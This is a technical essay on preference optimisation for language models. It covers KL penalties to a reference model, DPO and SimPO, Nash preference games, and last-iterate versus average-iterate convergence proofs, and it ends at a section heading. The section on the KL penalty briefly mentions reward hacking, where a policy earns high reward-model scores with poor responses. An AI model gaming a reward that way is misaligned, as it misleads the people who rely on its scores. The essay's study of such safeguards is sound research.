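# Preference optimisation with and without a KL penalty to a reference model: what each guarantees

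## Preference games, reference models and the KL penalty

Preference optimisation trains language models on comparisons. People, or other models standing in for them, pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and training then makes responses of the preferred kind more likely. This stage comes after pre-training on a large amount of text and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Most methods keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as a *reference model* and subtract a penalty from the training objective as the new model drifts away from it. The penalty is called the *KL penalty* because drift is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some methods that treat preference as a game between two models aim for a solution defined without the penalty. Many of the field's mathematical guarantees depend on the penalty, so removing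 it changes both what can be proved about the trained model and how the model behaves.

### From comparisons to scores

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of preference data. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response suggests an apology, an explanation and a new deadline; the other amounts to saying only that you were busy. An annotator prefers the first, and the dataset records the prompt, the winning response and the losing one. Annotators disagree, so the quantity of interest is the probability P(y ≻ y′) that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′.

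The *Bradley–Terry model* compresses all these probabilities into one number per response. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y) and that only differences between scores matter:

P(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that leads by one point wins 73% of comparisons, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula from an older theory of choice, in which a person perceives each option's score plus some random noise and picks the option with the larger total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which is a skewed bell-shaped distribution, the result is exactly this formula. In practice, trainers fit a *reward model* to the data by minimising the sum of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))) over all recorded comparisons, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues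 (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the fit unchanged, so only the differences between scores are meaningful.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against those scores. In this literature a language model is a *policy*, written π: for each prompt x it defines a probability distribution over responses y. The standard RLHF objective is to find the policy that maximises

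E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the response y comes from π, π_ref is the reference model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. (Authors also write τ as β, λ or 1/η.) For a single prompt the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and large when the new policy often produces responses that the reference model almost never would. Training code estimates it by sampling responses from the new policy and averaging the log ratio, rather than summing over all possible texts (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

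The objective has an exact solution, which is also the starting point of direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / τ)

Suppose the reference model gives a good response 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, and the good one scores one point higher. With τ = 1, the best policy gives the good response 23% of the time, and with τ = 0.1, more than 99.9% of the time. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the good response.

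*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model: to preserve what the reference model already knows, and to limit reward hacking, in which the policy earns high scores from the reward model with poor responses. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used such a penalty in 2026. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) points to two successful pipelines for training reasoning, DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, that omit it. But reasoning training typically rewards answers that a program can check, which removes much of the worry about a faulty reward model, so these successes are weak evidence about training on human preferences.

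### Preferences that no score fits

Take three responses, A, B and C. Everyone prefers A to B, everyone prefers B to C, and everyone prefers C to A. Any Bradley–Terry scores for them would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, use this cycle as a test case and write it as a *preference matrix* P. Each entry is the probability that the row response wins against the column response, minus one half:

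| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| B | −½ | 0 | ½ |
| C | ½ | −½ | 0 |

No real group of people would be this unanimous and this circular at once, but milder cycles arise more easily and don't require anyone to hold circular preferences. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes a population of three types. Relabelled to match the matrix, the first type always prefers A to B, the second B to C, and the third C to A. On every other pair, each type is indifferent and picks at random. If the types are equally common, A beats B with probability ⅓ · 1 + ⅔ · ½ = ⅔, and likewise B beats C and C beats A. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but a population can have them even if no individual does.

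A reward model trained on cyclic data still assigns scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks responses by their average win rate against the candidates in the dataset. In a perfectly balanced cycle, every response wins half its comparisons, so all the scores are equal and the penalised RLHF objective returns the reference model, however unevenly that model spreads probability across the responses.

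Munos and colleagues then unbalance the population slightly. If the first type makes up 31.3% of people and the others 34.3% each, B has the highest average win rate, and a policy that maximises the score alone gives B every time. If the first type is instead slightly more common than the others, the same procedure gives A every time. This jump comes from maximising the score with no penalty. Under the penalised objective, the probabilities depend smoothly on the scores, so a shift of two percentage points in the population would move the policy only slightly unless τ were tiny.

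### The preference game

Munos and colleagues proposed to drop the score and work with the win probabilities directly. In the *preference game* two players each submit a policy, and the payoff to π against π′ is P(π ≻ π′), the chance that a person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. A *Nash equilibrium* of this game is a policy that no opponent beats more than half the time:

π* = argmax_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

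John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that at least one equilibrium exists when the set of responses is finite. Social choice theorists call such an equilibrium a maximal lottery. In the three-response cycle, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the time each. In the unbalanced population above, it gives A and B 34.3% of the time each and C 31.3%, so here a small change in the population makes a small change in the policy even without a penalty. Where preferences fit Bradley–Terry scores, the top-scoring response beats every other one, which makes it a *Condorcet winner*, and the equilibrium is to always give that response.

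To say how far a policy is from equilibrium, theorists use the *duality gap*. For a game with matrix P it is

gap(π) = 2 · max_a (Pπ)_a

(Pπ)_a is the probability that response a beats the policy π, minus one half. Checking single responses is enough, because an opponent that mixes several can do no better than the best response in the mix. For the policy that always plays A in the unanimous cycle, π = (1, 0, 0) and Pπ is the first column of the matrix, (0, −½, ½). The largest entry is ½, in the row for C, so the gap is 1. This is the largest possible gap, since an opponent who always plays C wins every time. A policy that plays A half the time and B and C a quarter each has a gap of ¼, and the best opponent beats it 62.5% of the time. For the uniform policy, every entry of Pπ is zero, so the gap is also zero.

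A small gap is a different goal from a high reward, and *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that it is harder to learn because the opponent adapts. The paper also observes that most analyses assume the game is fixed and known. They cover how fast an algorithm computes the equilibrium of a given matrix, but not how many human comparisons it takes to learn the matrix.

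The KL penalty enters the game through a second version of the payoff. In the *regularised game* of Munos and colleagues each player pays for its own drift from the reference model:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

This game has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the *original game*, without the penalty, can have many. This equilibrium is the target of Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, but it is generally a different policy from any equilibrium of the original game. Suppose, for example, that 80% of people prefer response A to response B, and that the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. The equilibrium of the original game is to give A always. In the regularised game, the equilibrium odds of A to B are the reference odds, 1 to 9, multiplied by e^(0.3/τ), where 0.3 is the amount by which A's win rate against B exceeds one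 half. With τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy gives A 69% of the time. An opponent who always gives A beats this policy in 59% of comparisons, so its gap in the original game is about 0.19, although no opponent can exploit it in the regularised game. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that the regularised equilibrium loses the guarantee of winning at least half the time against every competitor. The size of this loss depends on τ. In this example, lowering τ to 0.05 raises A's share to 98%.

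### The last policy and the average policy

Training produces a sequence of policies. A theorem that "the algorithm converges" may mean that the final policy approaches equilibrium (*last-iterate convergence*), or only that the mixture of all the policies in the sequence does (*average-iterate convergence*).

The cycle shows how much these can differ. Against a policy that mostly plays A, a player gains by moving towards C. Once the policy mostly plays C, the player gains by moving towards B, and then by moving back towards A. Munos and colleagues note that the usual self-play algorithms can circle an equilibrium in this way without converging. Suppose training spends equal time on "always A", "always C" and "always B" in turn. Each policy has a duality gap of 1, the worst possible, but their even mixture has a gap of 0.

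The mixture is a good solution to the game in theory, but it is awkward to use with language models. To deploy it, a company would have to keep every model from the training run and draw one at random to answer each prompt. Liu and colleagues ran their algorithms for up to 42 rounds on a model with 1.5 billion parameters; an average over a run of that length would mean keeping 42 models loaded, with about 63 billion parameters in total. They add that, to their knowledge, no one had built such a system. Averaging the models' parameters into a single network takes little compute, but that network doesn't in general produce the average of the models' outputs. Munos and colleagues, who tried a version with a moving average of the parameters, describe it as a first-order approximation to the true mixture. So a proof that the average iterate converges, even at a fast rate, doesn't establish the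 same for the single model a company would release.

### Three uses of KL

Papers in this literature use the expression KL(π ‖ π_ref) with different policies as π_ref. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) allows its "reference policy" to be the initial fine-tuned model, the policy from the previous update, or some other prior. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) compares its method with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and gives GRPO a KL penalty of strength 0.04. In GRPO's original setup, the penalty pulled the policy towards the fine-tuned checkpoint. In the comparison, it pulls the policy towards its latest snapshot, because those models train from scratch and have no such checkpoint. The same formula has a quite different effect when the reference changes, as the example with A at 10% and an 80% preference shows.

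A KL penalty towards a *fixed* reference model changes the optimal policy. With τ = 0.1, that policy gives A 69% of the time, and even perfect training can't improve on this, however long it runs.

A penalty to the *previous policy* only limits the step. The basic update of this kind is

π_(t+1) = argmax_π { η · P(π ≻ π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t) }

where η is the step size. In the example with η = 1, each update multiplies the odds of A by e^0.3, or about 1.35. Ten updates bring A to the same 69%. Twenty bring it to 98%, and the limit is 100%, the equilibrium of the original game. The KL term is zero whenever the policy stands still, so it has no effect on which policies are resting points. Liu and colleagues point out that one such step has the same mathematical form as the whole RLHF objective, with the previous policy in the reference model's place. This is probably where much of the confusion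 starts.

Practical RLHF often uses both devices together. PPO, the algorithm behind much early RLHF, limits its steps by clipping. Once the ratio between a token's new and old probability leaves a narrow band around 1, the objective stops rewarding further movement in that direction. Training also includes a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned reference model, a combination Lambert calls "double regularization". Lambert adds that many language-model runs take only one gradient step per batch of data, so the clipping never takes effect and only the penalty restrains the model.

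He and colleagues merge the two into one objective with total strength τ, a share α of it pulling towards the initial model π₀ and the rest towards the current policy π_t. They show that the solution is

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π₀(y)^α · π_t(y)^(1−α) · exp(A(y) / τ)

where A(y), the advantage, is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward. Their formula also gives a neat check on the distinction. At a resting point π_(t+1) and π_t are equal, and solving for that policy gives π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / (ατ)), up to normalisation. This is the ordinary penalised optimum with strength ατ. The share that pulled towards the current policy has dropped out of the destination altogether; it affected only the route.

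The remaining use is a penalty to a reference that trainers periodically replace. They solve the penalised problem, make the solution the new reference, and solve again. With τ = 0.1, A's probability rises from 10% to 69%, 98% and then 99.9% over three rounds. Each round has a biased target, but the bias moves with the reference. Liu and colleagues build their method on this idea, and others reached it through engineering. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that over a long training run the KL term came to dominate the loss and updates shrank, and that resetting the reference to a recent snapshot let the model keep improving. If trainers reset the reference after every update, the penalty only limits how far each update moves the model.

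In theory, resetting the reference model is equivalent to weakening the penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, the policy after i rounds is the one that a penalty of strength τ/i to the original reference would give. In practice, no round quite reaches its optimum, so the two procedures can behave differently. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared resets with a penalty lowered on that schedule. Lowering the penalty round by round did better than keeping it constant, but worse than resetting. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near the region where the last round found the reward model to be reliable, while a weaker penalty to the distant original reference doesn't.

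A *regularisation-free* method is one whose target is an equilibrium of the original game, without a KL penalty. The term describes only the target, so the updates can still include a KL term. Chen and colleagues call their result "unregularized", although every update in their algorithm contains a KL term that ties the new policy to an earlier one.

Such a method also still depends on the initial model. Liu and colleagues explicitly consider only policies whose responses the fine-tuned model could already produce, and their equilibrium is an equilibrium among those policies. The step-limited update has the same restriction because it multiplies existing probabilities, so a response that starts at zero stays there. A language model gives nearly every string of text some probability above zero, so in practice the difficulty is with very small probabilities. If the initial model gives A once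 in a million times rather than once in ten, the update above needs 47 steps instead of 8 to make A the more likely response. These step counts are for exact win probabilities. A trainer who learns from sampled responses would have to draw about a million of them to see A once, and annotators can't prefer A until it has been sampled.

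## Convergence proofs that depend on the penalty

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the KL penalty to express rewards in terms of policies. Nash-MD and the game methods that followed it use the penalty to pull every update towards a single equilibrium. Both arguments divide by the penalty coefficient τ, so neither applies when τ = 0. Without the penalty, DPO has no usable loss, while the game methods still have a well-defined update but may never converge.

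### The constant that cancels in DPO

Fix a prompt, and write Z for the constant that makes the probabilities of the penalised optimum sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ_y π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ)

Solving this formula for the reward gives

r(y) = τ · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + τ · log Z

Substitute this into the RLHF objective and the reference model drops out. For any policy π,

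E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = τ · log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π*)

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) states the result in this form, which makes the proof short. The term τ · log Z doesn't depend on π, and the last KL divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximiser.

The awkward part is Z, a sum over every possible response, which no one can compute for text. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, set out how DPO avoids it. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both rewards contain the same τ · log Z. For a winning response w and a losing response l, the subtraction leaves

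r(w) − r(l) = τ · log(π*(w)/π_ref(w)) − τ · log(π*(l)/π_ref(l))

DPO replaces π* with the policy being trained, applies −log σ to this difference, and minimises the average over the recorded comparisons. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and unlimited data cover every response, the policy that minimises this loss is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective.

At τ = 0 the difference is zero for every policy, so the loss is always log 2. The underlying problem is that without a penalty, the reward can no longer be recovered from the policy. The optimal policy always gives the response with the highest reward, whether that reward is higher than the others by one point or by a hundred.

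A small positive τ avoids this in theory, but the fit becomes extreme. Suppose people prefer one response to another 75% of the time, a score difference of log 3. To fit this, training must multiply the reference model's odds of the preferred response over the other by 3^(1/τ), which is about 59,000 at τ = 0.1 and about 5 × 10^47 at τ = 0.01.

DPO's guarantee needs preferences strictly between 0 and 1 as well as a positive τ. If all annotators agree, or if the dataset holds a single comparison per prompt, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, so no finite gap minimises it. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, under such extreme preferences, DPO converges to a deterministic policy regardless of τ. Raheja and Pochhi also point out that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, so the constraint doesn't restrict the policy during training.

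### Dropping the reference model

Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) removes the reference model from the loss altogether. As Raheja and Pochhi present it, each comparison contributes

−log σ( s · log π(w)/|w| − s · log π(l)/|l| − γ )

where |w| and |l| are the lengths of the two responses, s is a scale factor and γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. Dividing by length is meant to counter a bias towards long responses.

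SimPO is reference-free, but it isn't regularisation-free in the sense of the previous section, because its target isn't an equilibrium of the original game. The simplest case shows what the target is instead. Take γ = 0 and responses that all have length n. If the data cover every pair, the minimiser is

π(y) ∝ exp(n · r(y)/s)

where r is the Bradley–Terry score that best fits the data. DPO would give the same policy with τ = s/n and a reference model that treats all the responses alike. So in this case SimPO has exchanged the fine-tuned reference model for a uniform one, and something very like a penalty is still there. Raheja and Pochhi class the margin γ as SimPO's regulariser, though raising γ actually drives the winner and loser further apart.

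This target differs from the equilibrium in the previous section's unbalanced population, where 31.3% of people are of the first type. Ranked by average win rate, and so by Bradley–Terry score, the responses are B, then C, then A. The equilibrium gives A and B equal shares and C the least, so no choice of s makes the target match it.

### What the penalty adds to the game

An equilibrium policy has to be a best reply to itself. In the regularised game, a player who faces a fixed opponent π has the ordinary RLHF problem, with the win probability P(y ≻ π) in place of the reward. The closed-form optimum therefore applies, and the equilibrium satisfies

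π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it still has to be solved for. But the equation already implies that the equilibrium has *full support*, meaning that it gives every available response a positive probability. Because a win probability lies between 0 and 1, no response can fall below e^(−1/τ) times its reference probability. At τ = 0.1, even a response that loses every comparison keeps at least 1/22,000 of its reference probability. An equilibrium of the original game can give such a response zero probability.

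Munos and colleagues prove that the equilibrium is unique by comparing the players' incentives at two different policies. For one player, the incentive to shift probability towards response y is, up to a constant,

F(π)(y) = P(y ≻ π) − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

For any two policies π₁ and π₂ these incentives satisfy

Σ_y [F(π₁)(y) − F(π₂)(y)] · [π₁(y) − π₂(y)] = −τ · [KL(π₁ ‖ π₂) + KL(π₂ ‖ π₁)]

The human preferences cancel on the right-hand side because P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) always add up to one, whether or not the preferences contain cycles. Only the penalty remains, and it makes the total negative whenever the two policies differ. Game theorists call this property *strong monotonicity*. The incentives pull any two policies together, and the pull grows with the distance between them.

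Suppose both policies are equilibria. Then neither player gains by moving towards the other policy, so the left-hand side must be at least zero. This is possible only if π₁ and π₂ are the same. At τ = 0 the right-hand side is zero for every pair of policies, so the argument does not rule out two different equilibria.

### Nash-MD

Nash-MD makes the pull explicit. Before each update, it blends the current policy with the reference model by multiplying their probabilities:

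m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ)

This is a *geometric mixture*. The new policy is then an improvement on the mixture, judged by comparisons against the mixture:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ m_t))

Write π_τ for the regularised equilibrium. The proof by Munos and colleagues has three steps. Blending in the reference model shrinks the old distance KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) by the factor 1 − ητ and adds some terms that involve the reference. The improvement step then adds η · [½ − P(m_t's opponent π_τ wins)], plus an error of at most 2η². Finally, the reference terms and the win probability combine into exactly the regularised payoff of π_τ against m_t. An equilibrium policy never scores below ½ in its own game, so this combination can only help, and what remains is

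KL(π_τ ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) + 2η²

With a constant step size the error term would stop the bound from reaching zero. Munos and colleagues let the step size fall as η = 2/(τ(t+2)), which gives

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T+1))

The last iterate converges at rate O(1/T), with a constant that doesn't depend on how small the reference probabilities are. Munos and colleagues contrast this result with Shani and colleagues' analysis of a similar method, in which the rate is slower when the reference model gives some responses very little probability.

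The strength of the penalty matters much more. Reducing the bound to 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. At τ = 0, the mixture is the current policy, the shrinking factor is 1, and the inequality allows the distance to grow by 2η² at every update.

The theorem applies to policies stored as a table of probabilities, with exact win probabilities. For a language model, no one can compute the mixture over whole responses, so Munos and colleagues blend the two models' probabilities one token at a time. Each token then has its own normalising constant, so the resulting policy generally differs from m_t. They leave the size of the difference to future work. Their experiments also hold the mixing weight fixed, while in the theorem it falls as 2/(t+2).

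### Mirror descent, and the line that fails

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, drop the mixture as an opponent. In their method, INPO, the policy plays against itself:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(ητ) · π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

This is *mirror descent* on the regularised game, and it needs samples only from the current model. The normalising constant cancels through the same subtraction as in DPO. INPO fits the difference in log-probability between a winner and a loser to a fixed target, after subtracting the shares due to π_ref and π_t. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the update above is the unique minimiser of this loss. The proof does not require τ to be positive, because the previous policy still anchors the loss. However, the proof that repeated updates converge no longer holds when τ = 0.

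Zhang and colleagues prove an O(1/T) rate for the last iterate, on the assumption that no probability strays from its reference value by more than a fixed factor during training. Liu and colleagues do without this assumption and get a faster rate. For a constant step size η of at most τ/(τ² + ½), they prove

KL(π_τ ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ/2) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t)

so the distance falls exponentially. At τ = 0.1 the largest permitted step is about 0.2, and the distance halves at least every 70 updates. Since the regularised equilibrium is never further than 1/τ from the reference model in KL divergence, about 700 updates are enough to reach a distance of 0.01, against the 80,000 from the Nash-MD bound.

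The dependence on τ is visible in the line just before the result:

(1 − ητ/2) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_(t+1)) ≤ (1 − ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ π_t) − (1 − ητ − η/(2τ)) · KL(π_(t+1) ‖ π_t)

The term η/(2τ) appears because each update is computed against π_t, but the opponent has become π_(t+1) by the time the update is complete. When the last bracket is zero or positive, we can drop the final term and the exponential rate follows. The limit on the step size is exactly this condition. As τ goes to 0, η/(2τ) grows without bound for any fixed step size, and the range of permitted step sizes shrinks to nothing. The coefficients of the two distances to π_τ also both become 1, so there would be no contraction even without the delay term.

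A single update in the unanimous three-response cycle shows that this is a weakness of the algorithm, not just of the proof. Suppose the policy starts with A at 50% and B and C at 25% each, and η = 1. The equilibrium is uniform, and its KL distance from the starting policy is 0.057. One update without the penalty raises the distance to 0.061. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference model, the same update lowers it to 0.050, although the step is larger than the theorem permits. If an equilibrium of the original game gives every response a positive probability, the unpenalised update moves the policy away from it at every step, unless the policy is already an equilibrium. The increase in distance is the logarithm of the average of exp(η · margin) under the current policy, where each response's margin is its win probability against that policy, minus one half. The margins average to zero under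 the current policy, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm is positive unless they are all zero.

For the average of the policies, however, Zhang and colleagues bound the duality gap by a quantity of order 1/√T that contains no 1/τ, so this guarantee still holds without the penalty.

It is doubtful how far these results apply to real training. In their INPO runs on a language model, Liu and colleagues set the step size η to 100 or 500 and fixed ητ at ⅓, so τ was about 0.003 or 0.0007. At η = 100, the resulting τ is small enough that their theorem requires a step size of at most about 0.007, some 15,000 times smaller than the one they used. The runs may well converge anyway, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

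### The wrong equilibrium

All these proofs lead to the equilibrium of the regularised game. Two responses are enough to show what that costs. Suppose that people prefer response a to response b 60% of the time, and that the reference model gives a with probability 0.1. In the original game the only equilibrium is again "always a", and the regularised odds of a to b follow the same formula as in the earlier example with an 80% preference:

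(1/9) · exp(0.1/τ)

where 0.1 is the amount by which a's win rate exceeds one half. The last column of the table gives the number of mirror-descent updates within which Liu and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the distance to the regularised equilibrium halves.

| τ | Probability of a | Win rate against "always a" | Duality gap in the original game | Updates to halve the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
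| 0.1 | 23% | 42.3% | 0.15 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 45% | 44.5% | 0.11 | 280 |
| 0.02 | 94% | 49.4% | 0.01 | 1,700 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | just under 50% | 0.0001 | 6,900 |

At τ = 0.1, the fully trained policy gives the less popular response more than three times as often as the popular one. In the 80% example, with the same penalty and reference model, the policy gave the better response 69% of the time. The penalty therefore affects narrow majorities most, because a weaker preference has to offset the same reference odds. For a to be the more likely response, τ must be below 0.046 when the preference is 60%, and below 0.14 when it is 80%.

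*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off for its own solver. A stronger penalty speeds up convergence but moves the limit further from the original equilibrium. To avoid this trade-off, the method periodically replaces the reference model, as COMAL does.

In this game the penalty isn't even needed for convergence, since the unpenalised update approaches "always a", as it did in the 80% example. The proofs need the penalty because of games with cycles, and a trainer usually doesn't know in advance which prompts have cycles.

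Whether the limit is "wrong" also depends on the penalty's purpose. Munos and colleagues introduce it for cases where the preference model is more accurate near the reference policy, or where the trained policy should stay close to one known to be safe. On that view, the bias towards the reference model is deliberate, but it removes the guarantee of winning at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues claim that guarantee for INPO's target only if the KL terms are negligible.

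### How large the bias can be

A general bound follows from the definition of the regularised equilibrium. No opponent π′ can gain by deviating from π_τ, so

P(π′ ≻ π_τ) − τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½ − τ · KL(π_τ ‖ π_ref) ≤ ½

and therefore

P(π′ ≻ π_τ) ≤ ½ + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

An inequality in Liu and colleagues' convergence proof for COMAL gives the same result. The strongest opponent can always be a policy that gives only one response, y, and that policy's KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/π_ref(y)). If p is the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any available response, no opponent wins more than ½ + τ · log(1/p) of the time, and the duality gap is at most 2τ · log(1/p).

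In the two-response example, p is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the bound on the gap is 0.46, three times the true value. At τ = 0.01, the bound is 0.046, and the true gap is several hundred times smaller.

The bound soon becomes vacuous as responses get longer. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so log(1/p) grows in proportion to length. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 37%, which is high for the least likely response available. Then log(1/p) is about 100, and the bound on an opponent's win rate exceeds 100% for any τ above 0.005.

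Some of this weakness is real bias, not just a loose inequality. Suppose everyone prefers this 100-token answer to every alternative. Its odds in the regularised equilibrium are about e^(−100) · e^(0.5/τ). At τ = 0.01 this is e^(−50), so the equilibrium policy would almost never produce the answer.

The bound is tighter if many wordings are about equally good. Let S be a set of good answers, and consider an opponent that gives only answers in S, in the same proportions as the reference model. Its KL divergence from the reference is log(1/π_ref(S)), which depends on the total probability of S rather than the probability of any one wording. If good answers make up 1% of what the reference model produces, then at τ = 0.01 this opponent wins at most 54.6% of the time, however long the answers are. The bound is therefore informative for opponents that reweight what the reference model already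 does, but weak for those that produce specific text the reference model almost never would.

Lowering τ until the worst case is also acceptable weakens the convergence guarantee. To guarantee a duality gap below 0.1 when log(1/p) is 100, τ has to be 0.0005 or less. At τ = 0.0005, the mirror-descent theorem guarantees only that the distance to equilibrium halves every 2.8 million updates. That figure assumes exact win probabilities. When the trainer has to learn them from samples, *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* shows that standard iterative methods can become exponentially less efficient as 1/τ grows.

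## Convergence proofs that average policies or move the reference

Two established methods avoid the regularised game's trade-off between fast convergence and a small bias. One runs self-play with no penalty and averages all the policies it produces. The other keeps the penalty but moves the reference model each time training has solved a game, so the pull towards the initial model fades.

### Averaging the policies of self-play

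*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) gives a general result for averaging policies. Its method, SPO, works with any *no-regret* learner, meaning one whose total loss over T rounds exceeds that of the best fixed choice in hindsight by an amount, the *regret* Reg(T), that grows more slowly than T. Game theorists already knew that two no-regret learners playing each other reach an equilibrium on average, but the paper shows that a preference game needs only one. If two copies start from the same policy, they face the same losses in the first round, because one player's gain is the other's loss and the rules treat both alike. They therefore make the same update, and the same happens in every later round, so the policy can play against itself instead of a second copy. The average policy is then an equilibrium up to an error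 of 2 · Reg(T)/T, on a scale where preferences run from −1 to 1.

The simplest learner to analyse is *multiplicative weights*, the game-theoretic name for the step-limited update described earlier:

π_(t+1)(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t))

Taking logarithms gives an exact formula for the distance to any fixed opponent π′:

KL(π′ ‖ π_(t+1)) = KL(π′ ‖ π_t) − η · [P(π′ ≻ π_t) − ½] + log Σ_y π_t(y) · exp(η · [P(y ≻ π_t) − ½])

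The last term is at most η²/8. This follows from Hoeffding's lemma, because the win probabilities lie between 0 and 1 and average ½ under π_t. Now add up the formula over T updates. The intermediate distances cancel, and the final distance can't be negative, so

(1/T) · Σ_t [P(π′ ≻ π_t) − ½] ≤ KL(π′ ‖ π_1)/(ηT) + η/8

The left-hand side is the win rate of π′ against the even mixture of all T policies, minus one half. Let D be the largest possible value of KL(π′ ‖ π_1), which is log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in the initial policy. Setting η = √(8D/T) makes the two terms on the right equal, and the mixture's duality gap is then at most √(2D/T).

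*Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, the successor by Zhang, Yu and colleagues to their INPO paper, states the same result with a looser constant, 4√D/√T. The bound contains no τ and doesn't need the INPO analysis's assumption that probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference model's.

For a policy that starts with three responses at 50%, 25% and 25%, D is log 4, and 277 updates guarantee a gap below 0.1. If D is 100, as for the 100-token answers in the previous section, the same guarantee takes 20,000 updates. With a fixed reference model and the same target, mirror descent needed up to 2.8 million updates to halve its distance to equilibrium. Averaging needs far fewer updates, but it produces a mixture of 20,000 models.

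Swamy and colleagues remark that one never has to keep such a mixture, because a weighted average of policies is itself a policy. This is true in their setting, where the set of policies is convex. The policies that a fixed network architecture can represent generally don't form a convex set, so for a language model the averaged policy may not correspond to any single network of that architecture.

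Zhang and colleagues offer a different defence, which is that RLHF often runs for only about three rounds, and three models are few enough to deploy together. But with only three rounds, the theorem guarantees very little. A duality gap never exceeds 1, so the bound √(2D/T) tells us something only if it is below 1. With T = 3, that happens only if every response starts with a probability above 22%.

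Two well-known methods for language models approximate the multiplicative-weights update and inherit its guarantee. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced SPPO, which in each round fits log(π(y)/π_t(y)) to

η · (P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½)

where P̂ is an estimated win rate. The exact update also subtracts the logarithm of a normalising constant, and SPPO replaces that logarithm with η/2. In the comparison tables of Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, and of Chen and colleagues, SPPO needs Õ(1/ε²) updates to reach a gap of ε, where Õ hides logarithmic factors. This is the same rate as √(2D/T), and it applies only to the average policy. The estimates are expensive too. According to Zhang and colleagues, an error below 0.1 in one response's win rate can take more than 100 comparisons.

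Direct Nash Optimization, which Rosset and colleagues introduced in 2024, fits differences in win rate with a cross-entropy loss. According to Wu and colleagues, its theory bounds the error from fitting each round to a finite sample. Liu and colleagues class its convergence as average-iterate only, and note that the result assumes a bound on how far log-probabilities move from their initial values. These results apply to the theoretical form of the algorithm, which needs each response's win rate against the whole current policy. They don't cover the version that trainers can readily run, which uses the DPO loss on pairs with a large quality difference and which Zhang and colleagues describe as iterative DPO.

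### Why the last policy moves away

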